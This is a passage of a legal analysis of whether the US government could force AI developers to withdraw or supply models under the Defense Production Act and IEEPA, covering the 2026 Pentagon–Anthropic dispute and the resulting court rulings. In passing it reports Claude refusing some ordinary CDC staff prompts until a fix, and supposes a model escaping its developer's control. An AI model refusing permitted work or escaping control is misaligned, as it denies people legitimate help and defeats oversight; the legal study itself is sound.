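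If the government wins the argument that section 101(b) does not cover services, it could weaken its case elsewhere. On that reading, Congress protected civilians' access to copper but left the president free to control banking, telephone calls and medical care without any finding of scarcity. A judge who noticed this would want clearer evidence that Congress intended this result.

### The major questions doctrine and Title I

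The major questions doctrine would let a court act on that suspicion. Rozenshtein observes that Congress clearly authorised some compulsion, because the DPA is an explicit statute for directing the economy. But he adds that a demand becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to existing products. An order to stop supplying a product to anyone is far from priority access, so by this reasoning it would be harder to defend.

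The developer would also argue that the government's reading permits too much. If allocation includes allocating none, and the president decides what promotes the national defense, a president could take a messaging app, a painkiller or a make of car off the market in the same way. Yet Congress restricted much smaller steps elsewhere in the Act, which rules out price controls without a joint resolution and gasoline rationing among end-users without Congress's approval. The government could reply that these exceptions support its reading, because Congress listed what it wanted to exclude and did not list software.

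Long disuse of the power would count against the government here too. The 2020 and 2026 orders weaken that objection for export restrictions, but do little to weaken it for a domestic shutdown. A court would probably hold that Title I does not authorise a direct order to withdraw a model from everyone. The weakest premise is the one about whether allocating can include allocating none.

### Buying up all the capacity

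An official might try to get the same result with rated orders, which have a much stronger legal basis. Suppose a developer's servers can answer 10 million requests an hour. The public sends up to 7 million an hour, and federal agencies send a steady 200,000. A rated order for 1 million requests an hour would leave capacity for 9 million, so the public would notice no change.

Now suppose an agency places a rated order that reserves all 10 million requests an hour for 90 days. The developer must fill that order first and has nothing left for anyone else, so the public can't use the model even though nobody has ordered the developer to withdraw it. The agency has to meet the developer's regular terms, so at an invented price of one cent per request, the order's 21.6 billion requests would cost $216 million.

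But the agencies need only 432 million of those requests, or 2 per cent. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Limitations on placing rated orders* (2012) bars a buyer from using a rated order to obtain more of an item than it needs, except to meet a minimum purchase quantity. This order is for fifty times what the agencies need. A rated order must also carry a statement certifying it for national defense use, and the official who signed this order would be certifying a purchase of mostly idle servers.

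A court could call that a pretext. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court refused to let the department add a citizenship question to the census because its stated reason did not match the evidence of why it had acted. If officials had warned a week earlier that the model was too dangerous for the public, the developer could cite those warnings as evidence. It could also argue that it sells answers and does not offer idle servers as a service. That argument would be weaker if it already sold reserved capacity to large customers.

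The developer might restore public access by renting more servers, unless the order also covered capacity it acquired later. The government would also need a separate order for each cloud company that offers the model.

Such an order is easier to defend when the government needs to use the model heavily itself than when it only wants the model withdrawn. For example, criminals might be using the model to find flaws in hospital software, and the government might need 9.5 million requests an hour for a month to find and repair those flaws first. The public would then lose nearly all access as a side effect of a lawful purchase.

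### The four test orders under Title I

A general shutdown by directive would probably fail in court, for the reasons already given, but it could still work for a while. Commerce can send an allocation order directly to a company, which must comply as far as it can even if it tells the department that it cannot comply fully. Rozenshtein expects that a company facing a formal order under the Act would most likely comply under protest and seek a temporary restraining order.

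A foreign-access ban has the best chance, because the scrap order is a fairly close precedent. Commerce could direct a developer to allocate all its service to people in the United States. It would need to show that computing capacity was too scarce to meet defense needs and that cutting off foreign customers would help. If the real reason was that hostile hackers were using paid accounts, the shortage would be another pretext. A ban modelled on the scrap order would also depend on location, not nationality, so the Brazilian engineer in Ohio would keep access while an American working in Berlin would lose it.

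Title I is least suited to a weights takedown. Anyone can copy published weights without leaving less for others, so there is no shortage to manage and the government does not have to wait for a copy. Commerce could call the weights a product, and therefore a material, and issue a directive prohibiting their distribution. But removing the files would not free up anything for national defense.

Stopping a model that a company uses only internally raises different issues because the model has no customers. Section 101(b) would hardly matter, since the order would not affect a civilian market. The company could refuse a rated order for the model's services under the rule that lets it refuse to supply what it makes only for itself. Diverting the data centre to other work is more promising. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the government could, in theory, order companies that fail to meet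 government licensing requirements to put other work ahead of developing dangerous models, though it calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of Title I. The government would have to supply enough other work to fill the chips. If the dangerous model needed only a small part of the data centre, the company could keep running it alongside that work.

### When Title I expires

All of this assumes that Title I is in force. After the Act lapsed in 2025, Congress at first revived it only until January 2026. The Act's use on 22 October 2026 suggests that it was still in force after its later September deadline. According to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026), the purpose was to spend $150 million on fuel production, which uses the Act's funding powers, not Title I. But most of the Act expires under the same clause, so Title I was probably in force too.

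The DPA's next expiry date is uncertain. A stopgap funding bill extended a law on sharing information about cyber threats to 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). Congress may have given the DPA the same date, but that is a guess. If it did, an official who issued an allocation order in early December could lose the authority for it within days, and the developer could argue that its duty to obey had ended too. Only the power over energy supplies in section 101(c) continues through a lapse.

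### What H.R. 7688 would change

A bill in the House of Representatives, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to 30 September 2031 and narrow Title I. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it by 41 votes to none in April 2026. By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The February draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would delete the words "or appropriate" from section 101(a). The president could then allocate only what was "necessary" to promote the national defense. A developer could use that change to argue that the government should first have tried a milder measure, such as asking for better safeguards.

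The February draft would also add conditions to section 101(b). The president could control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Control could last up to a year, with one extension of up to 180 days if the president reported to Congress that it was essential. The emergency requirement would apply only to control of the civilian market, so ordinary rated orders would not need an emergency. The Congressional Research Service describes the requirement more broadly, as a condition on invoking Title I generally.

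These conditions would not be hard to meet in a real AI emergency. The president could declare the emergency, and a year is much longer than most withdrawals would need to last. The draft also keeps the word "material" in section 101(b), so the government could still argue that neither the old limits nor the new ones apply to a service.

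## The Pentagon's 2026 threat to use the Act, and the court ruling that followed

In February 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's model, Claude, for purposes that Anthropic's contract terms prohibited, so the order would have made the company supply a service, not withdraw one. Hegseth never issued the order, and no court has decided whether he could have. The government punished Anthropic in other ways, and the resulting lawsuits show what evidence and procedure judges expect when officials call an AI company a danger to national security.

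### The dispute over lawful uses

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for military work allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, which existed only in the contract.

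In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered staff to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

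The Pentagon mainly objected to a supplier having a say in military decisions. It said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that commanders face uncertainty if a critical system's supplier reserves control over its lawful uses.

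### From the DPA threat to a government-wide ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the DPA to designate Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei publicly refused, saying the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

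President Trump responded on social media at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

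Neither post mentioned the DPA, and none of the measures that followed relied on it. But the government was still trying to compel some supply. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Neither named a statute that would require Anthropic to do so.

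On 4 March Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, which the Pentagon based on two procurement statutes. The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days. Other agencies had already begun cutting off access.

### The same model on new terms, or a retrained model

It was unclear from Hegseth's threat exactly what a DPA order would have required. The day after the meeting, Rozenshtein wrote that the government could either demand the existing model without the contractual limits or demand that Anthropic retrain it to remove its safety restrictions.

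The demand for the existing model is easier to defend. The government would say that it wanted a product Anthropic already made, with the same weights and abilities, and that only the terms of sale would change. Title I lets the president attach conditions to an allocation, and those could include new terms. Anthropic would reply that the limits are part of the service, and that Claude without them is a product it does not offer to anyone. It could also cite the rule that lets a supplier refuse buyers who will not meet its regular terms.

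Charlie Bullock, who has analysed how the DPA applies to AI, thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agrees but thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. Evidence in the later lawsuit also helps the government on this point, because the limits existed only in writing and Anthropic could have removed them without changing the model.

But changing the contract would not stop refusals that result from a model's training. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some staff prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. If the Pentagon had met similar refusals, it might have needed a retrained model.

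An order to retrain would raise the question of whether the DPA can make a company supply something it does not already make. James Baker, the former military appeals judge, notes that federal agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, have said it can. Baker thinks the text does not go that far, and that Congress should have stated such a power clearly if it intended one. The government could answer that the Act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology item. But according to evidence Anthropic gave in the lawsuit, engineers can't update a Claude model like ordinary software and must train a new model to replace it. That makes it hard to describe a retrained Claude as an existing product.

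Rozenshtein compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general statute that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. In one case a magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that Congress had chosen not to grant the authority the government wanted. The government would have a better case under the DPA, which expressly allows compulsion, but a court might still hesitate to make a company build something fundamentally at odds with its product.

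Anthropic could also have argued that forced retraining violated the First Amendment by making it express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that principle extends. Courts have not settled whether it covers training a model.

### How compelled supply differs from withdrawal

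Both of these demands would have required Anthropic to provide more of a service rather than withdraw it, which is a more natural use of the DPA. The Pentagon wanted Claude for military work, so an order to supply it would have been connected to defense production, unlike a shutdown.

An order to withdraw a model would avoid some of the problems with compelled supply. The developer would not have to make anything new, so Baker's objection would not apply, and the government would not be forcing engineers to train a model to behave in ways their company opposes. It is still unclear whether a power to allocate a service includes a power to end it.

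A court victory for the Pentagon in February would therefore have done little to support a general shutdown, but it might have helped support a ban on foreign access. If the president could rewrite a developer's terms of service as a condition of allocation, the government could argue that he could also require the developer to serve only people in the United States.

The supply chain designation was not a withdrawal order either, because it concerned what the Pentagon and its contractors bought, and Anthropic could keep offering Claude to the public. Hegseth's post went further. It would have made every military contractor choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and the government conceded in court that no statute authorised this. It also accepted that the designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments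 in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

### The evidence behind the designation

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order and one of the designations on 26 March, 27 days after the posts. On 27 August she granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, finding no factual dispute that required a trial.

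The designation Lin reviewed rested on section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which Congress passed in 2010 to let the Pentagon exclude suppliers from sensitive national security systems. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The secretary must also tell congressional committees which alternatives the department considered. Pentagon regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk.

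Almost all of the government's justification was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its limits. He described the model as a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or ways for the company to interfere. He also wrote that the company had demanded an approval role in operations, questioned one military use of Claude and become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

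The evidence undermined much of this. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the model is running on Pentagon systems, and that the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new model before approving it. The "approval role" was Michael's description of Anthropic's offer to consider exceptions to the two limits if the Pentagon called in real time. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in the military operation, but Amodei had confirmed before the designation that the company did not object.

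The government then stopped relying on the danger of a sudden shutdown and argued instead that Anthropic might hide flaws in a future version of Claude. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

### What Judge Lin decided

Lin held that the measures were unlawful retaliation for speech. The government had to show that it would have taken them even if Anthropic had never criticised it publicly. But the Pentagon had accepted the same two limits for years, while giving Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and praising Claude. Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute became public, and the government acted the day after Amodei's statement.

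She also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by damaging its reputation and barring it from federal work without first giving it notice or a chance to respond. At a hearing, Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about the company's ability to shut Claude down.

Lin found that the designation failed under the Administrative Procedure Act for several reasons. Section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, but Anthropic had openly disagreed about contract terms. Hegseth had asserted that milder measures were unavailable, but the record contained no discussion of them. Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, had written the risk assessment in place of the under secretary for intelligence. Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. She also held that nine agencies, including the Pentagon, had acted unlawfully by ordering an end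 to their use of Anthropic's products.

Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had no authority under *Youngstown* to order the whole government to stop using its products. Lin ruled that the company had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling gives little help to a president who wants to order a model withdrawn without statutory authority, because telling federal agencies what to use is very different from telling a private company to stop serving its customers.

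Lin found that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the designation set aside, and refused to delay the injunction by a week. The Pentagon remained free to end its contracts lawfully and choose another supplier. According to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, the government was expected to fight the ruling. It had already appealed against the March injunction, but both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the court in Washington ruled.

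### The opposite result in Washington

The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged the designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April the court refused to suspend it but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

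At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said a model might not work as the government wanted and was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*.

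The court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September, with Henderson dissenting. Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its information systems posed a risk covered by the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also found no constitutional violation and held that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job.

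On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress requires (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to a narrower kind of threat (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

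### Lessons for a withdrawal order

Neither court interpreted the DPA or considered an order to switch off a model for the public. But a developer challenging a withdrawal order would probably make many of the same arguments as Anthropic, and Lin's ruling suggests how officials could prepare for them.

Officials should gather their evidence before announcing a decision. In an emergency that might mean only a short memo, but it should contain test results or intelligence about the particular model and explain why milder measures, such as blocking certain requests, would not be enough. If every advanced model poses the same danger, the developer will ask why the government has singled out its product.

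Officials should also hear from the developer first if they can. Courts allow the government to act without warning when delay would defeat the purpose, for example when it freezes a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. A weights takedown could qualify, because advance notice might prompt people to download the files. Skipping even a brief consultation before a general shutdown would be harder to justify if the danger was weeks away. This part of Lin's ruling may not fully apply to a withdrawal order, since it depended on Anthropic's reputation and its right to compete for government work. A developer ordered to withdraw a model might have to base its claim on the loss of its ordinary business instead.

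Public statements can undermine an order that a court might otherwise have upheld. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" in one post, and Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance" in another. Lin treated both posts as evidence of the government's real motive. But hostile remarks do not automatically defeat an order. In another 2026 case, a federal appeals court rejected a retaliation claim despite hostile talking points issued with an executive order, because the order had a legitimate national security basis and the government would have issued it anyway. A president who announced a withdrawal by describing the model's dangers would have a much stronger legal position than one who attacked the developer's politics.

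The government's explanation also needs to fit its other actions. Lin found it hard to believe that the Pentagon considered Anthropic a saboteur when Hegseth had just threatened to designate the company as essential under the DPA. The day after the formal designation, Michael told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, and in April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Similarly, officials who withdrew a model from the public as too dangerous but kept using it themselves would need to explain why. They might have a good reason, such as that trained staff were using it on a secure network.

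The government's argument for deference is still serious. Its lawyers told Lin that AI models are so large and opaque that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. Officials may have to act on a prediction, sometimes using intelligence they cannot publish, and a judge who demands proof may get it only after the harm is done. Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but found no articulable basis for suspecting Anthropic of sabotage. The majority in Washington was more willing to leave the judgement to the secretary.

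Even if the Washington ruling stands, it would do less to support a withdrawal order. The ruling concerned what the Pentagon allows in its own systems, and a customer does not normally need strong evidence to stop trusting a supplier. A withdrawal order would decide what everyone else may use. In the free speech part of her ruling, Lin gave the government less latitude when it uses sovereign power over private business than when it acts as a buyer.

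## Whether emergency sanctions power reaches an American developer

Presidents impose most economic sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). They use it to freeze foreign officials' money and to forbid Americans to trade with hostile governments, and an order can take effect on the day the president signs it. Unlike the DPA, IEEPA expressly lets the president prohibit transactions. But it applies only where a foreigner has an interest in the property involved, and Congress has exempted most international trade in information. President Trump ran into that exemption in 2020, when he tried to ban the video app TikTok.

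### Threats, verbs and foreign interests

Under the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*, the president may act only against the threat that the emergency declaration covers, and that threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad.

The need for a declared emergency is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Chief Justice John Roberts observed in *Learning Resources* that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including the one President Carter declared during the Iranian hostage crisis. Another, declared by President Obama in 2015, concerns cyberattacks from abroad. A president who feared that foreign hackers were using an American model might not need a new declaration. Courts also tend not to interfere with declarations. In *Marland v. Trump* (2020), one of the TikTok cases, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania suggested that declaring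 an emergency may be a political matter that courts cannot review, but held that they can review what the government does under it.

The requirement is harder to meet when the danger comes from inside the country, as it would if criminals in Ohio were using the model or if it had escaped its developer's control in California. The government could argue that attackers abroad would soon copy the method. That is a weak basis for calling the threat substantially foreign, though a court might hesitate to contradict the president.

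*Presidential authorities*, section 1702 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, lets the president investigate, regulate, compel, void or prohibit a long list of activities, including acquiring, holding, using, transferring, importing and exporting property. The president may also block these activities during an investigation. Justice Elena Kagan counted nine verbs and eleven activities, which makes 99 possible actions. All of them are limited to property "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest", and either the property or the person dealing with it must be subject to American jurisdiction.

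Several other provisions of section 1702 would help the government. The president can demand reports under oath about the transactions concerned. Officials can show a judge classified evidence without showing it to the company. A company that obeys in good faith cannot be held liable for doing so, so a developer that cut off paying customers would not owe them damages. A company that disobeys faces a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a wilful violator can go to prison for up to 20 years. The maximum sentence for refusing a demand for information under the DPA is one year.

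The president must also consult Congress "in every possible instance" before using these powers, and must immediately send it a report explaining the threat and the measures, but neither step gives Congress a veto.

Emergency sanctions power can reach an American company. In 2001 the Treasury Department, which administers most sanctions, froze the assets of the Holy Land Foundation, a charity in Texas that it accused of funding the Palestinian group Hamas. The charity argued that Hamas had no legal claim to its money. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected that argument in 2003 and accepted the Treasury's definition of an interest in property, which includes indirect interests of any kind. So a court would ask how much of a developer's business a foreign party has an interest in.

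### A developer with foreign customers, investors and servers

Suppose a Californian developer offers one hosted model to 20 million subscribers in the United States and 5 million abroad. A Norwegian fund owns 8 per cent of its shares. The developer does 80 per cent of its computing in Ohio and the rest in a data centre it leases from an Irish company.

The foreign subscribers are the easiest for the president to reach. Each has a contract with the developer and has usually paid in advance, which gives the subscriber an interest in the account. Leaving aside the exception for information, the president could prohibit the developer from serving them. This would be a partial withdrawal, with five million people losing access. The statute refers to foreign nationals as well as foreign countries, so the order could also cover the Brazilian engineer in Ohio, whom an allocation order modelled on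 the scrap rule would miss.

The president could block the Norwegian fund's shares, so that the fund could not sell them, vote or receive dividends, but the model would stay online. To reach the model, the government would have to argue that a shareholder has an interest in everything the company owns, including its servers. Under ordinary corporate law, shareholders own shares in the company, not its assets. The Treasury also takes a narrower view, automatically treating a company's property as blocked only if people on its sanctions list own at least half of the company. If an 8 per cent holding were enough, a president could shut down almost any large American company, since nearly all have foreign shareholders.

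The Irish data centre belongs to a foreign company, so the president could forbid the developer to use it. American users would keep the model, but the service might slow down until the developer replaced the lost fifth of its computing capacity by renting more. If the president also cut off the foreign subscribers, the servers in Ohio would probably be enough, because those subscribers are also a fifth of the total.

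The main obstacle to a general shutdown is the 20 million American subscribers, because an American who pays an American company for answers from a computer in Ohio is not obviously dealing in foreign property.

A creative government lawyer might look for a foreign interest in the developer's equipment. Suppose a Japanese bank has lent the developer money and can seize the developer's chips in Ohio if the loan isn't repaid. The bank has an interest in the chips, and "use" is one of the eleven activities the president can prohibit under section 1702. Read literally, the section would let the president forbid the developer to use its own chips, which would take the model offline for everyone. This is the strongest textual argument for using IEEPA to order a general shutdown. Its success would depend on how literally a court was willing to combine the section's words.

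### What the tariff ruling means for a prohibition

The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026. President Trump had declared emergencies over illegal drugs and over trade deficits, and used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 per cent at one point. Several small businesses and twelve states sued.

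The Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in section 1702. Roberts, writing for the majority, found these words insufficient because a tariff is a tax, and when Congress lets presidents impose tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and normally limits the rate or duration. The government could not find any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. IEEPA also lets the president regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the statute unconstitutional.

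The majority split over the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation for powers of vast significance. Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett applied it. Kagan and Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the ordinary meaning of the text was enough to decide the case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), Jackson also relied on committee reports from the 1970s, which describe a power to freeze and control foreign property. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued in dissent that Congress had authorised tariffs clearly enough and that, in any event, courts should not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs.

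A developer fighting a shutdown could not safely rely on the doctrine after this ruling. Only three justices applied it to IEEPA, in a case about taxation, a power that belongs to Congress alone. Roberts left open how the doctrine would apply to other powers involving foreign affairs, and Gorsuch wrote that it may have less force where the president and Congress share authority over a subject. But Kagan's method could lead to much the same result as the doctrine. She reads a grant of power in context and considers whether Congress would likely have delegated so much. She gave weight to the fact that no earlier president had used IEEPA for tariffs, and no president has used it to shut off an American company's service to American customers.

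The ruling is more favourable to the government on the power to prohibit, because "prohibit" is one of the nine verbs, so the government would not have to stretch "regulate". The majority contrasted tariffs with measures IEEPA allows, such as blocking imports and prohibiting transactions. Its examples included a 2001 ban on diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone and a ban on dealings with people who threatened the Middle East peace process. Kavanaugh pointed out that nobody disputed the president's power to stop all imports from a country, and thought it made little sense that he could not charge a one-dollar tariff on them. The majority replied that a tariff is a different kind of measure from a prohibition, not a milder one.

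The argument based on the bank's interest in the chips is weaker. The majority described the nine verbs as tools for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". Kagan similarly wrote that each of the other 98 actions lets the president restrict or control foreign commerce. An order that stopped a Californian company from serving customers in Ohio would fit neither description in any ordinary sense, and the Japanese bank would only be a pretext. The majority expressly declined to define the full extent of the president's power over imports, so its description does not settle the point. Still, a court that refused to combine "regulate" and "importation" into a power to tax would probably refuse to combine "prohibit" and "use" into a power over every business with a foreign lender.

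### The exceptions for communication and information

Even when a foreign interest is clear, the president may not use IEEPA to "directly or indirectly" regulate or prohibit certain activities. Two of these exceptions matter for AI.

The older exemption, in the statute since 1977, protects any "postal, telegraphic, telephonic, or other personal communication" that does not involve a transfer of anything of value.

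Congress added the informational materials exception in 1988, after officials had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries and the Treasury had restricted how Americans could pay for materials from Cuba. The exception, also called the Berman Amendment after Representative Howard Berman, protects the import and export of information and informational materials, whether or not the trade is commercial. In 1994 Congress extended it to information in any "format or medium of transmission" and added compact discs and CD-ROMs to a list of examples that already included publications, films and photographs. Members of Congress explained in a conference report that they meant the exception to be broad, and that no embargo should restrict information that the First Amendment protects.

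The exception does not protect exports that would violate the espionage laws. It also does not protect exports that the government controls under two sections of an older export statute, though one of those sections counts only where the controls serve the country's policies on weapons proliferation or terrorism. Congress repealed both sections in 2018 but never updated the reference to them. The government would argue that the exclusion now covers controls under the replacement statute. A developer would answer that nothing can be "otherwise controlled" under a section that no longer exists. The government's reading is more sensible, though less literal.

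### How the TikTok and WeChat bans failed

On 6 August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA against TikTok, an app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance and used by more than 100 million Americans. He said that the Chinese government could use the app to collect Americans' data and spread propaganda. The Commerce Department then said it would bar app stores from distributing or updating TikTok after 27 September. From 12 November, it would also bar American companies from providing the hosting and network services TikTok needed.

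Commerce tried to avoid the exceptions by prohibiting only transactions between businesses. It said TikTok users could keep exchanging information with one another, but they could not have done so for long, because the app would have stopped working.

On 30 October the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania granted a preliminary injunction to three TikTok users who earned money from their videos, one of them up to $10,000 per video. The court relied on the informational materials exception, finding the videos comparable to the films and artworks on Congress's list. The government argued that its target was TikTok's commercial dealings and that any burden on the videos was incidental. The judge rejected this argument because courts had accepted similar ones before 1988, when Congress added the word "indirectly" to rule them out. The judge looked instead at the order's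 effect, which would have been to stop over 100 million Americans from sharing videos with each other and with 600 million users abroad.

TikTok and ByteDance brought their own case, *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Judge Carl Nichols blocked the app-store ban hours before it was due to begin, and blocked the remaining prohibitions on 7 December. He used a narrower test than the court in Philadelphia. In his view, the government indirectly regulates something only if controlling it is one of its goals, so an unintended burden is allowed. He took the goals from the documents behind the decision, not from what government lawyers later argued in court. Those documents showed that officials wanted to stop data from reaching China and propaganda from reaching Americans. Commerce had itself defined the data to include "text, images, video,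 and audio".

Nichols found that the ban probably violated both exceptions. On personal communications, the government argued that every message on TikTok had value for the company. Nichols replied that telephone companies and postal services also profit from carrying messages, yet Congress had protected calls and letters. The exception depends on whether the people communicating transfer something of value to each other. On informational materials, ASIL Insights (2021), a publication of the American Society of International Law, reports that he thought the exception covered both the data and the propaganda. The government argued on appeal that he had misunderstood the ban's purpose.

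The Congressional Research Service's *Restricting TikTok (Part I)* (2023) reports that a federal court blocked the restrictions on WeChat, a Chinese app for messages, social media and payments, on First Amendment grounds. The users who sued in San Francisco relied on WeChat to talk to family in China and to other Chinese speakers in the United States, and had no real substitute. The judge had serious doubts about whether the government could cut off their main way of communicating when milder measures were available, such as banning the app from government devices. She also thought the government had offered little evidence about WeChat in particular.

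President Biden withdrew the orders in June 2021, and the parties dropped the cases before any appeals court reviewed the rulings. The three injunctions were preliminary, so the judges decided only that the challengers were likely to win or had raised serious questions. The government lost each time, and the rulings remain the closest precedents for using IEEPA to take a popular online service away from Americans.

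The constitutional obstacle has since become smaller. In 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to American app stores and hosting, a restriction the president had been unable to impose under IEEPA. The Supreme Court upheld the law against a First Amendment challenge in January 2025.

### Whether the exceptions protect an AI model

TikTok carries videos between people, whereas a hosted model produces something new for each user. It is therefore not obvious whether the two exceptions apply to AI, and the answer may differ for a model's outputs, its subscriptions and its weights.

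When a subscriber in Berlin asks a model in Ohio to summarise a book, the developer exports text. The developer would argue that this text is information, and that Congress protected information in every format, including formats not yet invented. It could quote the conference report, which describes an exception that applies to any type of information.

The government's best reply comes from *United States v. Amirnazmi*, a 2011 case about a chemical engineer who had broken the sanctions on Iran, partly by supplying software. The Treasury's rules for Iran exclude from the exception any materials "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. The appeals court accepted that rule and said the exception protects mass-produced materials but not those made to one buyer's specifications. A model generates each answer after the user asks for it, to fit that request. On this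 reasoning, the president could stop a developer from exporting an itinerary its model wrote for one user, though not a publisher from exporting a guidebook.

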